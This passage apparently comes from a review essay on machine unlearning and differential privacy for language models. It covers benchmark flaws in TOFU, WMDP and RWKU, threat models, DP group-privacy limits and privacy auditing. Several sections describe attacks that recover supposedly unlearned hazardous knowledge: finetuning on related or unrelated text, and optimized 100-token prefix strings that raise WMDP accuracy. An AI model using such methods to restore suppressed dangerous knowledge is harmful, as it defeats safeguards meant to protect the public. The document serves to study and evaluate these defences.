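Thaker and colleagues also argue that benchmarks encourage researchers to fit their methods to the test questions. Their keyword search, which scores almost perfectly on TOFU, is one example. ECO is more worrying because nobody intended the shortcut.

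The software that runs WMDP and MMLU adds a line before each question, introducing multiple-choice questions about a named topic. The word "college" often appears in MMLU topics but not in WMDP topics, and ECO's classifier separated the two benchmarks perfectly by relying on it. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing between two categories.

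Thaker and colleagues limit this criticism to the first version of the ECO paper, from June 2024. In their revision that October, Liu and colleagues describe training the WMDP classifier on synthetic questions and withholding the real forget questions until the evaluation. That would stop the classifier from memorizing the test, but it could still learn the "college" shortcut if the harmless training questions came with the same introductory line.

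Some papers reported success on the training questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, even though it includes separate test questions. RWKU requires a model to forget a famous person but remember closely related facts, without specifying which training data to remove. The baseline methods could not do both well, and Thaker and colleagues point out that the two goals may conflict. They recommend that benchmarks specify the data to remove and hold back some questions in formats that researchers have not seen.

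### Evidence of leaks

Most of these experiments show lost knowledge, and there is less evidence of leaks. ECO's answer about Abilov is a clear leak, but it is only one example. Thaker and colleagues also cite earlier work on Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model, which avoided the books when completing sentences but still answered multiple-choice questions about them accurately.

BLUR tests for hidden knowledge by finetuning the unlearned model on harmless text that does not contain the answers. For a model unlearned with gradient ascent, finetuning on paragraphs about the character Harry Potter raised the output's overlap with the original answers from 0.291 to 0.491. Text about wizards and magic raised it to 0.348, and meaningless filler text (Lorem Ipsum) barely changed it, at 0.292. Overlap rose more when the text was more closely related to the answers, which suggests that some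 of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

The overlap score may also rise because finetuning repairs the model's damaged English. With SCRUB, finetuning on Lorem Ipsum alone raised the Harry Potter score from 0.183 to 0.300, although the text contains nothing about the books. On RWKU, Lorem Ipsum lowered the score for all three methods tested, which contradicts the statement by Hu and colleagues that finetuning raised it in every case.

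### Better benchmarks and better metrics

Thaker and colleagues are sceptical about fixing benchmarks one flaw at a time, which they compare to a cat-and-mouse game. They still built BLUR, which Hu and colleagues present as a starting point that cannot guarantee rigorous unlearning. BLUR's joined questions are also easy to separate, since each part is a complete question.

Hu and colleagues therefore tried 50 questions that require knowledge of both Harry Potter and *The Lord of the Rings*, such as how the Weasley twins resemble Merry and Pippin. Another LLM rated the answers from one to five. In more than 80% of cases, the rating for correct information about *The Lord of the Rings* was below three. It is hard to know how much of this is due to unlearning, because the original model, Llama-2-7b, did not know the book very well either. It wrote in one answer that the One Ring "is not a physical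 object". It is also unclear how a model that has forgotten one of the two stories should answer.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues take a more controlled approach in *DUSK*. They construct documents in which the material to forget and the material to keep share some facts. A model retrained on only the material to keep would still learn the shared facts, so unlearning should remove only the facts that appear solely in the material to forget. This makes the right outcome clear, but the documents are artificial.

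Researchers can also test the metrics themselves. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), whose co-authors include TOFU's first author, Pratyush Maini, does this in a framework that combines existing benchmarks, methods and metrics. It also compares eight unlearning methods on ten metrics. If a metric cannot distinguish a model that knows a fact from one that does not, it is a poor guide to whether unlearning removed the fact. Testing metrics would help with problems like BLUR's word-overlap score, but not with choosing which questions to ask. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes benchmark construction as a bottleneck.

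Most benchmarks also skip finding the text to unlearn, a step that a company would face. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) study this step in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* with CleanSlate, a benchmark of 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. When someone asks a company to stop its model from reproducing a song, the company must find the relevant passages in its training data. The lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a restaurant review. A song can also overlap with older text, as The Weeknd's "Red Terror" does by quoting a poem from 1910.

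Jha and colleagues gave the model 100 characters of a work and checked whether it assigned a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact next 100. They then tried to make it forget 50 works and counted how many passages still met that threshold. When they used ordinary search tools to find the text and a method called SimNPO to unlearn it, the count fell by only about 21% for those 50 works and by slightly more for the other works. When they unlearned the test passages directly, the count fell by 99.4% for the 50 works but also by 86.3% for the others.

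The results depended heavily on the unlearning method. On three of the models, the same search results produced a 10.5% reduction with SimNPO and a 98.2% reduction with UNDIAL, but UNDIAL also suppressed 83.5% of the passages from other works. No combination removed the requested works while leaving the others mostly intact.

A model that no longer recites any lyrics might suit a company worried about copyright, so this collateral loss is less harmful than losing knowledge of virology. Factual questions about the songs and books are a better test of usefulness, because the model should still answer them. When SimNPO unlearned the test passages directly, accuracy on these questions fell by 6.5 percentage points on average, but by 21.9 points for Qwen3-8B. The same procedure also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a test of general reasoning by 37.6 points, which is too large a loss to justify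 removing 50 works.

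## What unlearning can and cannot guarantee about hazardous knowledge

It is harder to define what a model should forget when the target is hazardous knowledge than when it is a song, because hazardous knowledge has no single original text to start from. Thaker and colleagues recommend reserving "unlearning" for removing the influence of specific points in the training data. They would call it "censorship" or "alignment" to stop a model from revealing a dangerous topic, regardless of where the model learned about it. They do not discourage that work, but they want researchers to state its goal accurately.

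Only some of the popular benchmarks test unlearning under this definition. TOFU does, because the model was finetuned on the records it must forget. WMDP and Who's Harry Potter supply text that may or may not have been in the base model's training data, and RWKU specifies no training data.

WMDP therefore tests censorship rather than unlearning. A model retrained without WMDP's scientific articles might still learn the answers from other papers and textbooks, so perfectly unlearning those articles might hardly lower its score. A low score also does not show that the influence of any particular article is gone. Treating WMDP as a censorship test also makes a filter a legitimate solution.

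Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* but keep the term "unlearning". They call methods that aim to stop a model from producing certain content "heuristic unlearning" and treat them separately from exact and approximate unlearning.

It is harder to define what belongs to a topic than to say whether a document is in the training data. Hu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is botulinum toxin, which is both a medicine and a potential biological weapon. Refusing to answer would deny a patient ordinary medical information, but a good answer requires some knowledge of what the toxin does to the body. Hu and colleagues conclude that it is unclear what a well-unlearned model should say. Better unlearning methods would not settle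 this, because someone first has to decide how much harmless medical knowledge to give up.

### What an attacker can see and do

Most unlearning papers do not state a threat model, according to Thaker and colleagues, who suggest four things to specify. The first is what kind of prompts the user sends: ordinary questions, the most revealing questions an honest but curious user might think of, or deliberately corrupted text. The second is whether the user can download the weights or train the model further. The third, for a model behind an API, is whether users see only the answer or also the probabilities, how many questions they can ask, and whether the same question always gets the same answer. The fourth is whether anyone can still compare the model with older versions.

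Without this information, researchers tend to run every available attack on every method. That can be unfair to a method designed for honest users, which may reasonably preserve more of the model's ability than one designed to withstand arbitrary text. But researchers could also choose a threat model that makes their method look good. Thaker and colleagues note that it is more realistic for a company to restrict access to the weights than to restrict what people ask.

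Publishing the weights removes most of these restrictions. Anyone can run the model without the company's filters, see every probability, ask unlimited questions and keep old copies. Any protection must then be in the weights. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that later training can bring suppressed knowledge back, so suppression is weak protection once the weights are public.

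### Is the knowledge gone?

Some researchers therefore judge unlearning by what remains in the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, illustrate their standard with the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Suppose history had gone differently and the answer were 1949. If unlearning really removed the fact, the final weights would not be predictably different in that world. In symbols,

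$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, so zero means that the weights contain no clue to the answer. The definition works only for facts that are practically impossible to guess from other knowledge.

The choice between "unlearning" and "censorship" leaves out this third goal. Deeb and Roger do not care which document taught the model a fact, and they would not be satisfied if the model just stopped repeating it. For a dangerous model with public weights, this goal probably matters most.

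Nobody can compute the mutual information for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an adversarial test. They divide the facts to be removed into independent groups and give an attacker all but one group. If the attacker can get the model to answer questions about the remaining group, the unlearning only hid those facts. They tested three unlearning methods (RMU, GradDiff and training on incorrect answers) on the years of historical events, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. For every method, the attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

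The 88% is a ratio of accuracies, not the share of facts that survived, because guessing alone earns about 25%. If the original model scored 60%, for example, 88% recovery would mean a score of about 53%. That is about 79% of the original margin above guessing, so most of the knowledge would still be there.

Unlearning held up better on a fourth dataset of invented people and their birthdays. Deeb and Roger had to teach the model these facts by finetuning, and they warn that tests on such facts may overestimate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining. Thaker and colleagues recommend that researchers concentrate on unlearning finetuning data, as TOFU does, so that they can compare the result with a retrained model. For the same reason, those results might not carry over to the hazardous knowledge that models pick up in pretraining.

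Feng and colleagues doubt that tests of this kind can show whether knowledge remains after unlearning, because the test itself may supply the information it detects. They finetuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy then improved on questions about other invented authors it had never been trained on. The invented biographies must share patterns that help with guessing, so improvement after finetuning does not prove that a model kept the facts it was meant to forget.

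They make a related argument about prompts. Other researchers had previously computed a string of 100 tokens that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry about 1,500 bits. Specifying the right option for 55% of 1,300 questions takes about 1,430 bits, so in principle the string could contain the answers. But the researchers had computed it from fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how it could have held the answers to the other 1,290 or so.

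A further experiment by Feng and colleagues is more persuasive. They computed a string using a model they had deliberately overfitted to the WMDP test, then placed the string before questions to an ordinary model that had not undergone unlearning. The ordinary model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

The answer format also affects the results. With a computed string in front of the questions, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. In another of their tests, NPO made the answers slightly harder to draw out as letters but easier to draw out as text. Researchers using different formats could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same method. Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers report results in several formats and state how much information their test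 could have added. They also recommend testing for memorization, because unlearning has failed if the model still has a passage memorized, although passing the test proves little.

These criticisms weaken Deeb and Roger's result without overturning it. Deeb and Roger chose facts that reveal little about one another, which guards against the problem with TOFU, and they compared each unlearned model with the original model after the same treatment. But they scored multiple-choice answers, so it is less certain how much knowledge a user could get in free text. The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that these methods reliably erase knowledge. Certifying that a future method has erased it is much harder, because a test that finds no knowledge may simply be too weak.

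Looking inside the model might avoid some of these problems. Hong, Yu and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, propose tracking a concept's traces in the weights as well as testing the model's behaviour. But nobody can yet reliably read the knowledge stored in a large model, so *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* studies unlearning in a two-layer network, where researchers can read the stored knowledge directly.

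### Exact methods and differential privacy

Thaker and colleagues would prefer guarantees that do not depend on test questions, so they recommend work on exact unlearning. This could involve dividing a model into parts, as SISA does, or storing removable data in a separate structure on top of a base model. They suspect that exact unlearning may be as much a problem of system design as of algorithms. Existing exact methods mostly apply to smaller models or to finetuning data, and researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of unlearning for LLMs. Thaker and colleagues mention one candidate, the mutual information between the deleted data and the unlearned model. Deeb and Roger also use mutual information, but apply it to the answer to a question rather than to the training data.

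Thaker and colleagues also recommend building in privacy from the start, in particular through differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change what a training procedure produces. A randomized procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes $E$,

$$\Pr[M(S) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S') \in E] + \delta.$$

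Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, for example, including a patient's record in the training data can make the model at most 1.105 times as likely to reveal that patient's diagnosis. A larger $\delta$ allows a small additional chance of breaking this limit. DP-SGD, the usual method for neural networks, limits the effect of each training example on each update and then adds random noise.

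The connection with unlearning is straightforward. If a single record barely affects the model, the model is already close to one trained without it, and the company has little left to remove when somebody asks for deletion. But many requests, or one request that covers many records, require group privacy. Suppose two datasets differ in $k$ records. One can get from the first to the second by changing one record at a time, and each step may multiply the probability by $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\delta = 0$, this gives

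$$\Pr[M(S) \in E] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S') \in E].$$

The table applies this to TOFU's forget sets, assuming $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for each record.

| Records to forget | Combined ε | Largest change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 question and answer | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 20 (one author) | 2 | 7.4 times |
| 40 (1% of TOFU) | 4 | 55 times |
| 200 (5%) | 20 | about 5 × 10⁸ times |
| 400 (10%) | 40 | about 2 × 10¹⁷ times |

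The guarantee is still meaningful for one author but not for 400 records, because an outcome with a probability of one in 10¹⁷ without those records could be certain with them. To reduce the combined $\varepsilon$ to 1, the company would need $\varepsilon = 0.0025$ per record, and the extra noise could make the model much less accurate. Thaker and colleagues hope that unlearning can sacrifice less accuracy. That seems possible in principle, because an unlearning procedure is given the records to remove, while differential privacy has to protect every possible group in advance.

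Neither exact unlearning nor differential privacy ensures that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, because both give guarantees about training records rather than about facts. If a thousand papers state the same fact, a differentially private model can learn it without depending much on any one of them. Private training is meant to learn such general patterns. Exact unlearning has a similar limit, because the model can learn or infer the same facts from documents that stay in the training data.

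### Training on private data with help from public data

The noise in private training often reduces accuracy a lot, and some of Thaker's other research asks whether public data can help recover it. A company might pretrain a model on public data without privacy protection, then use differential privacy only when finetuning it on sensitive records. Critics had pointed out that most tests of this approach used very similar public and private data. For example, all ten categories in CIFAR-10, a popular set of small images, also appear in ImageNet, a common source of pretraining data. Real medical records may resemble web data much less.

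Thaker, Wu and colleagues tested the approach on less familiar images in *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* (2023, presented at NeurIPS in 2024). They started from CLIP, a model trained on two billion images and captions from the web, and used three datasets, one of lymph node scans that may show tumours and two of satellite and aerial images. Without further training, CLIP classified 51.2% of the scans correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and 1.64% of the images in one of the satellite datasets, which has 62 categories.

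Public pretraining still helped on all three datasets, with $\varepsilon$ from 0.3 to 5. It raised accuracy by up to 67% over private training from scratch, though by at most 4% on the scans. The best method was to keep CLIP fixed and privately train only a linear layer on top. On one satellite dataset, finetuning the whole model was clearly better than training the linear layer when neither was private (58.2% against 42.1%), but the linear layer did better under private training.

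Thaker and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified model. Suppose the right answer to the private task depends on $d$ numbers, but public tasks show that all such answers lie in a much smaller space with $k$ dimensions. The private data then only has to locate the answer within that space. To reach an error of $\text{err}$, beyond any error in estimating the space itself, the learner needs roughly

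$$n \ge \frac{k}{\text{err}} + \frac{k}{\varepsilon\sqrt{\text{err}}}$$

private examples, so the cost grows with $k$ instead of $d$. Public data can help in this way even if it says nothing about the particular answer.

The theory covers linear regression, which Thaker and colleagues acknowledge simplifies what neural networks do. The experiments cover only three image datasets, and the shift was more extreme in some than in others. On the third, which has 45 categories, CLIP scored 56.3% without further training, better than the 41.9% from non-private training from scratch. The privacy guarantee covers only the finetuning records, so anything hazardous that a model learned in pretraining would be unaffected. The position paper warns that web data is often less public than researchers assume.

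Public data does not always help. *Lower Bounds for Public-Private Learning under Distribution Shift* (Setlur, Thaker and Ullman, 2025) studies how to estimate the average of a bell-shaped distribution in $d$ dimensions to within $\alpha$. The learner has $n$ private samples from that distribution and $m$ public samples from another bell-shaped distribution, whose average may differ by up to $\tau$.

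If $\tau$ is small compared with $\alpha$, Setlur and colleagues prove that the learner needs, up to constant factors, either

$$m \ge \frac{d}{\alpha^2} \quad\text{or}\quad n+m \ge \frac{d}{\alpha\varepsilon} + \frac{d}{\alpha^2}.$$

Either the public data alone must be enough to solve the problem, or the public and private data together must be enough to solve it privately. If $\tau$ is large, the $n$ private samples must be enough to solve it privately on their own, however much public data there is. Before this proof, it seemed possible that enough slightly wrong public data could make up for a shortage of private data. Setlur and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression.

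The two papers are compatible because they use public data differently. In the image experiments, it supplies useful features, which leaves less to learn from the private data. In the estimation problem, it supplies only an approximate answer to the same question, with no shared structure to exploit. The lower bounds show that a company cannot assume more public data will always reduce the accuracy lost to privacy protection, but they apply only to two idealised problems with bell-shaped data and do not show that public pretraining is useless for LLMs.

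### Checking a privacy guarantee

A proof of differential privacy gives an upper limit on $\varepsilon$, but a programming error could make the real system less private. An audit checks for this by estimating a lower limit. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (Liu, Boglioni and colleagues, including Thaker, 2025) studies audits that train the model only once, because older methods may need hundreds of training runs. The auditor sets aside some test images, adds a random half of them to the training data, and later guesses which ones the model saw. More correct guesses give a higher lower limit on $\varepsilon$.

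The simplest strategy is to guess that the model was trained on the images it does best on, but some images are easy even for a model that wasn't trained on them. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second model on other images to predict how well the audited model would do on each image if it had not been trained on that image. A result unusually far above the prediction suggests that the audited model was trained on the image. On CIFAR-10, this method raised the average lower limit from 0.208 to 0.253 with 47,500 training images, and from 0.098 to 0.268 in a smaller test where all 20,000 training images were audited.

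These low numbers don't prove that the models are private, because an audit can miss leaks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) reports that even auditors with much more access to the training process have measured at most about 4.5 in one run, against a theoretical limit of 8. Liu and colleagues' auditor has access only to the final model, and in that setting the gap between the measured value and the limit is generally still large.

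Thaker and colleagues recommend the same kind of guessing test, known as membership inference, to check whether unlearning has removed particular data. The test suits deletion requests because it checks whether a person's records still affect the model. Deeb and Roger reject it for hazardous knowledge, because a model can have learned a dangerous fact whether or not its training data included any particular document.
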